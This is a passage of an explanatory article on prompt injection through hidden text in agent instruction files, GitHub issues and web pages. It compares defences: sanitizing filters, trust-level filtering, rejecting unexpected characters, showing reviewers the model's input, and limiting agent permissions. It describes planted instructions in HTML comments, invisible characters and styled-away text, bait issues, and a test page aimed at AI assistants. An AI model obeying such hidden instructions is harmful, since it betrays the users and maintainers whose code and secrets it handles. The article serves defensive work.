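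The HTML filter caused a more serious problem by removing parts of code. Programmers also use angle brackets outside HTML, for example to state what type of data a variable points to. In May 2026, the contributor blackwell-systems reported in *fix(sanitize): preserve angle brackets inside code blocks and inline code* that the server treated these brackets as HTML even inside code blocks. An agent that asked for a bug report containing `mut_raw_ptr<int>` received only `mut_raw_ptr`. The agent would have tried to fix the bug using an incorrect copy of the code, and a person reading the report on GitHub would not have noticed. The proposed fix makes the filter leave code unchanged.

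That bug suggests why a developer might hesitate to clean whole files the same way, since deleting everything that resembles an HTML tag would ruin many source files. The server also has a tool that fetches files from a repository, and GitHub's announcement mentions issues and pull requests but not files. An agent that fetches AGENTS.md with this tool may well receive the file's comments and invisible characters unchanged.

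GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on assigned issues and opens pull requests, also filters hidden characters from comments and the contents of issues, according to GitHub's *Application card*. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* gives HTML comments as an example of "hidden characters", although they consist of ordinary characters. Neither document lists the filtered characters or states that the filter applies to instruction files. Microsoft fairly describes filtering as only reducing the chance of hidden harmful instructions.

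### Cleaning protects a reading path, not a file

None of these filters changes the stored file. Each one filters text on a particular route from storage to the model, so the same hidden text can still reach the model by another route that has no filter.

A test on a web page shows that the result depends heavily on the route a request takes. In September 2026, Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants (*Hidden prompts in web content*, 2026). Five were hidden, and one was a visible note addressed to the assistants. Saxton then asked a home-built system of agents about the bins in three ways: from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could write files, run commands and send email.

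Four of the six instructions reached the model. The system used an extractor, a program that takes the text out of a web page, and it dropped the other two, one in an HTML comment and one in an image's text description, because neither is part of the page's running text. The extractor did not apply the page's styling, so white text, text in a one-pixel element and text that a style rule kept off the screen all came through as ordinary sentences. How dangerous an instruction was made no difference to whether it reached the model.

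In all three runs, the agent gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. This is encouraging, but with only three runs, the formula given earlier for zero successes allows a true success rate of up to 63% for the instructions, even if the runs were fully independent. Saxton calls a refusal by the model "a behaviour, not a control" and does not rely on it either.

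The HTML comment never reached Saxton's model, but a comment in an instruction file reaches any model that receives the raw Markdown. The table compares the documented routes.

| Route to the model | What happens to hidden text |
|---|---|
| Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md | Block-level comments removed, except in code blocks |
| Claude opens CLAUDE.md with its Read tool | Comments kept |
| GitHub's MCP server returns an issue or pull request | Listed invisible characters, unsafe HTML and long code-block labels removed |
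| GitHub's MCP server returns a file | GitHub's announcement mentions no cleaning |
| Copilot cloud agent receives an issue or comment | "Hidden characters" removed, including HTML comments |
| Saxton's extractor reads a web page | Comments and image descriptions left out, text hidden by styling kept |

Graves argues that filtering in the tokenizer would be the most robust defence, because hidden characters would be removed whichever route they took to the model. But the filter would apply to every use of the model. If it removed all tag characters, the model could no longer read the emoji for the flag of England, and a user could not ask it to check a file for tag characters. The filter also would not help with HTML comments, which use the same characters as visible text.

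### Should a filter remove everything?

Removing all hidden text from everything an agent reads is simple and requires no judgement about who wrote it or why, but it also removes harmless hidden text. Nakibly and Babo oppose blanket stripping for this reason. They found only one countermeasure in use, on a platform that strips all HTML comments before its agent receives the text. This also disables the markers that projects use to coordinate their own agents.

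This objection is weaker for instruction files. A project may want to hide a coordination marker in a public thread because people are trying to follow the conversation. But AGENTS.md exists to instruct agents, so a rule meant for them can be visible. The remaining comments are mostly notes between maintainers, which the model does not need, so stripping them loses little. Stripping zero-width characters, however, does as much harm to a Persian project in an instruction file as it does anywhere else.

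Silently removing hidden text also prevents the model from warning the user about it. In the replay of real attacks, some models pointed out the hidden text, which they could do only because they had received it. A silent filter stops the attack, but the maintainer never learns of it, and the text stays in the file for the next agent that has no filter. A filter should at least record what it removes and tell the user.

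### Filtering by author

Nakibly and Babo propose filtering by author instead of format, so that the software strips hidden text from outsiders and keeps hidden text from the project's own members and bots. Of the 43 attacks in their data, 29 came from accounts with no connection to the target project and one from an account that no longer exists, so the filter would have stopped nearly all the attacks by outsiders. It would have let through the other 13, which came from the repository owner's account.

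Eleven of those 13 were the bait issues, which targeted the agents of visitors who didn't know the owner. A developer who downloads someone else's project and starts an agent in it faces the same problem. The filter trusts the project's members, who supply the AGENTS.md, but the developer may know nothing about them. Installing a skill from a public catalogue also raises this problem.

The filter would also have removed some legitimate text. GitHub labels an organization's members as contributors if their membership is private, and 299 of the 1,519 coordination markers (about a fifth) came from people with that label. Nakibly and Babo had to check the projects' commit histories to establish that they were insiders. Of the 345 defensive notices, 184 came from contributors or accounts with no connection to the project, mostly because the notices were part of a project's template. The loss may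 be smaller than it seems, since a notice about how to fill in a form is often no longer needed once the contributor submits the form. A more careful filter would compare hidden text with the project's templates and, as Nakibly and Babo suggest, flag anything that matches neither a template nor a known marker for review as an anomaly.

GitHub already offers filters of this kind. In public repositories, the MCP server's Lockdown mode withholds content written by anyone without permission to push changes. An agent that requests an outsider's issue gets an error, and the threads it reads omit outsiders' comments. This suits an agent that writes code for the team, but an agent that sorts bug reports from the public could hardly work with it.

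GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a more flexible version for GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that runs agents on repository tasks. GitHub Next, the company's research group, calls filtering by content "a cat-and-mouse game", because attackers learn to rephrase their text and maintainers have to keep adjusting the filter. Its own filter gives each item one of five trust levels:

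| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the project's main branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from anonymous users and new users with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users the project has blocked |

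A maintainer sets the lowest level that an agent may read. GitHub Next suggests "merged" for an agent that reviews code and "unapproved" for one that sorts reports. The "unapproved" setting would probably have excluded most of the outsiders' attacks in the GitHub study, along with honest reports from newcomers. A maintainer can let such a report through by giving it a label or, if the project allows it, a thumbs-up. The system logs everything it filters, so the maintainer can see what the agent missed and adjust the level.

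This ranking has a serious weakness for instruction files, because once a maintainer merges a change to AGENTS.md, every line of the file gets the highest trust level, including any line the maintainer could not see. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter depends on maintainers' endorsements and gives the example of an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account. An honest maintainer who approves a file after reading only the rendered page can cause the same problem. Filtering by author or approval therefore works best for issues and comments, and it can protect an instruction file only if maintainers can reliably see the whole file before they approve it.

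### Rejecting the file or showing the model's copy

A project can also refuse to merge an instruction file that contains unexpected characters, as Longshore's check for Claude Code plugins does. This keeps the characters out of the repository, so it protects every way of reading the file, including by agents that nobody on the project uses. Contributors then have to remove the characters or explain why they need them. Comments need a separate rule. A project could ban them from instruction files and keep maintainers' notes elsewhere, but tools that use comments to mark their own sections of the file might then stop working. The check also doesn't cover a skill from another source unless it runs again when the user installs the skill.

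The remaining option is to show the reviewer exactly what the model will receive, without deleting anything. The software would assemble the model's input, replace each invisible character with a label, as in the example with the flag and the family, and display the result next to the proposed change. Emoji and markers would keep working. This option addresses the original problem most directly, because the reviewer and the model would have the same text.

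Different agents can receive different input from the same file. Claude Code drops some comments and inserts the text of imported files, while Codex stops adding instruction files at a size limit. A project whose contributors use several agents would therefore need a way to view the input each agent receives. Claude Code already offers a small part of such a view. Its `/context` command lists the instruction files it has loaded, and a dialog asks for approval before a project's files can import others from outside the working folder. Both show only file names, so to read the contents the user still has to open the files in a program that may not display everything.

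A complete view would also be tiring to read. Labels on every non-joiner would make a Persian paragraph almost unreadable, so the software would have to omit labels where a character has its ordinary effect, as Leroy and Davis recommend for editors. The view is also useless if nobody reads it, and most changes to instruction files in popular projects receive no substantive review.

| Option | Other languages | Emoji | Templates | Projects' own markers |
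|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip everything | Persian spelling changes, and mixed Arabic or Hebrew text may lose its order | Flags such as England's and joined families break | Agents no longer receive hidden notices | Stop working |
| Strip by author | The same damage, but only in outsiders' text | The same damage, but only in outsiders' text | Notices in contributors' pull requests disappear unless the filter recognizes the template | Mostly keep working, if the filter identifies insiders correctly |
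| Reject unexpected characters | The project has to list the characters its languages need | The project has to allow valid sequences | No effect, unless the rule covers comments | No effect, unless the rule covers comments |
| Show the model's input | No damage, but labels can clutter the text | No damage | More text to read | More text to read |

Rejecting or displaying hidden text seems better than stripping it from instruction files, because these files change less often than a public discussion, a maintainer usually has to approve each change, and few of them need invisible characters. Stripping is still useful as a second layer, for example when an agent loads a file that nobody on the project has reviewed. It makes more sense as the main defence for issues and comments, because strangers write many of them and an agent may read them before any maintainer does.

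### Why an agent still needs limited permissions

An attacker does not have to hide anything. The planted AGENTS.md that Forever Security found was written in plain English, so none of the four options would have changed it. A system prompt that warns the model about untrusted skills may help, but the model receives the warning in the same stream of text as the attack.

Saxton therefore puts the limits outside the model. Only one context (a separate session with its own text and tools) may read web pages, and its tools cannot change anything. As a safeguard, a small program called a hook runs before every tool call. If a context has read a page, the hook blocks every later call from it that would write a file, send a message or run a command. The hook does not try to recognize attacks, so the page's wording makes no difference. After every change to the settings, Saxton replays sample tool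 calls to confirm that the hook still works. The hook adds a short delay to each call and requires a record of which contexts have read a page.

A coding agent cannot apply this ban on writing after reading to instruction files, because it loads AGENTS.md at the start of every session and then has to write code. The limits have to apply instead to what the agent can reach. According to GitHub, the Copilot cloud agent can work only in the repository where it is creating a pull request and can push only to a single branch, never directly to the main one. It has no access to the repository's or the organization's stored secrets unless someone adds them to its environment, and a firewall restricts its connections by default. A hidden instruction to send out a password would probably fail because this agent would have no password to send or the firewall would block the connection.

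GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the same approach in Agentic Workflows. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it should not, so the system keeps secrets away from the agent, checks every write by the agent before it takes effect, and logs all activity. In Claude Code, a user can set up a hook like Saxton's or a rule that denies certain actions. Anthropic says the software enforces such settings "regardless of what Claude decides to do", whereas the model may not follow the instructions in CLAUDE.md.

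For agents that read public issues, Nakibly and Babo recommend permissions that match the task. An agent that labels issues needs permission to read them and add labels, but not a credential that can change code. They also warn against letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate, since anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence the verdict.

Permissions cannot stop an attack that stays within the agent's normal work. If a line in AGENTS.md leads a coding agent to choose weak encryption, the agent needs only its usual ability to write code. It makes no connection that a firewall would block and pushes to the right branch, so someone still has to notice the weak encryption in the finished pull request.
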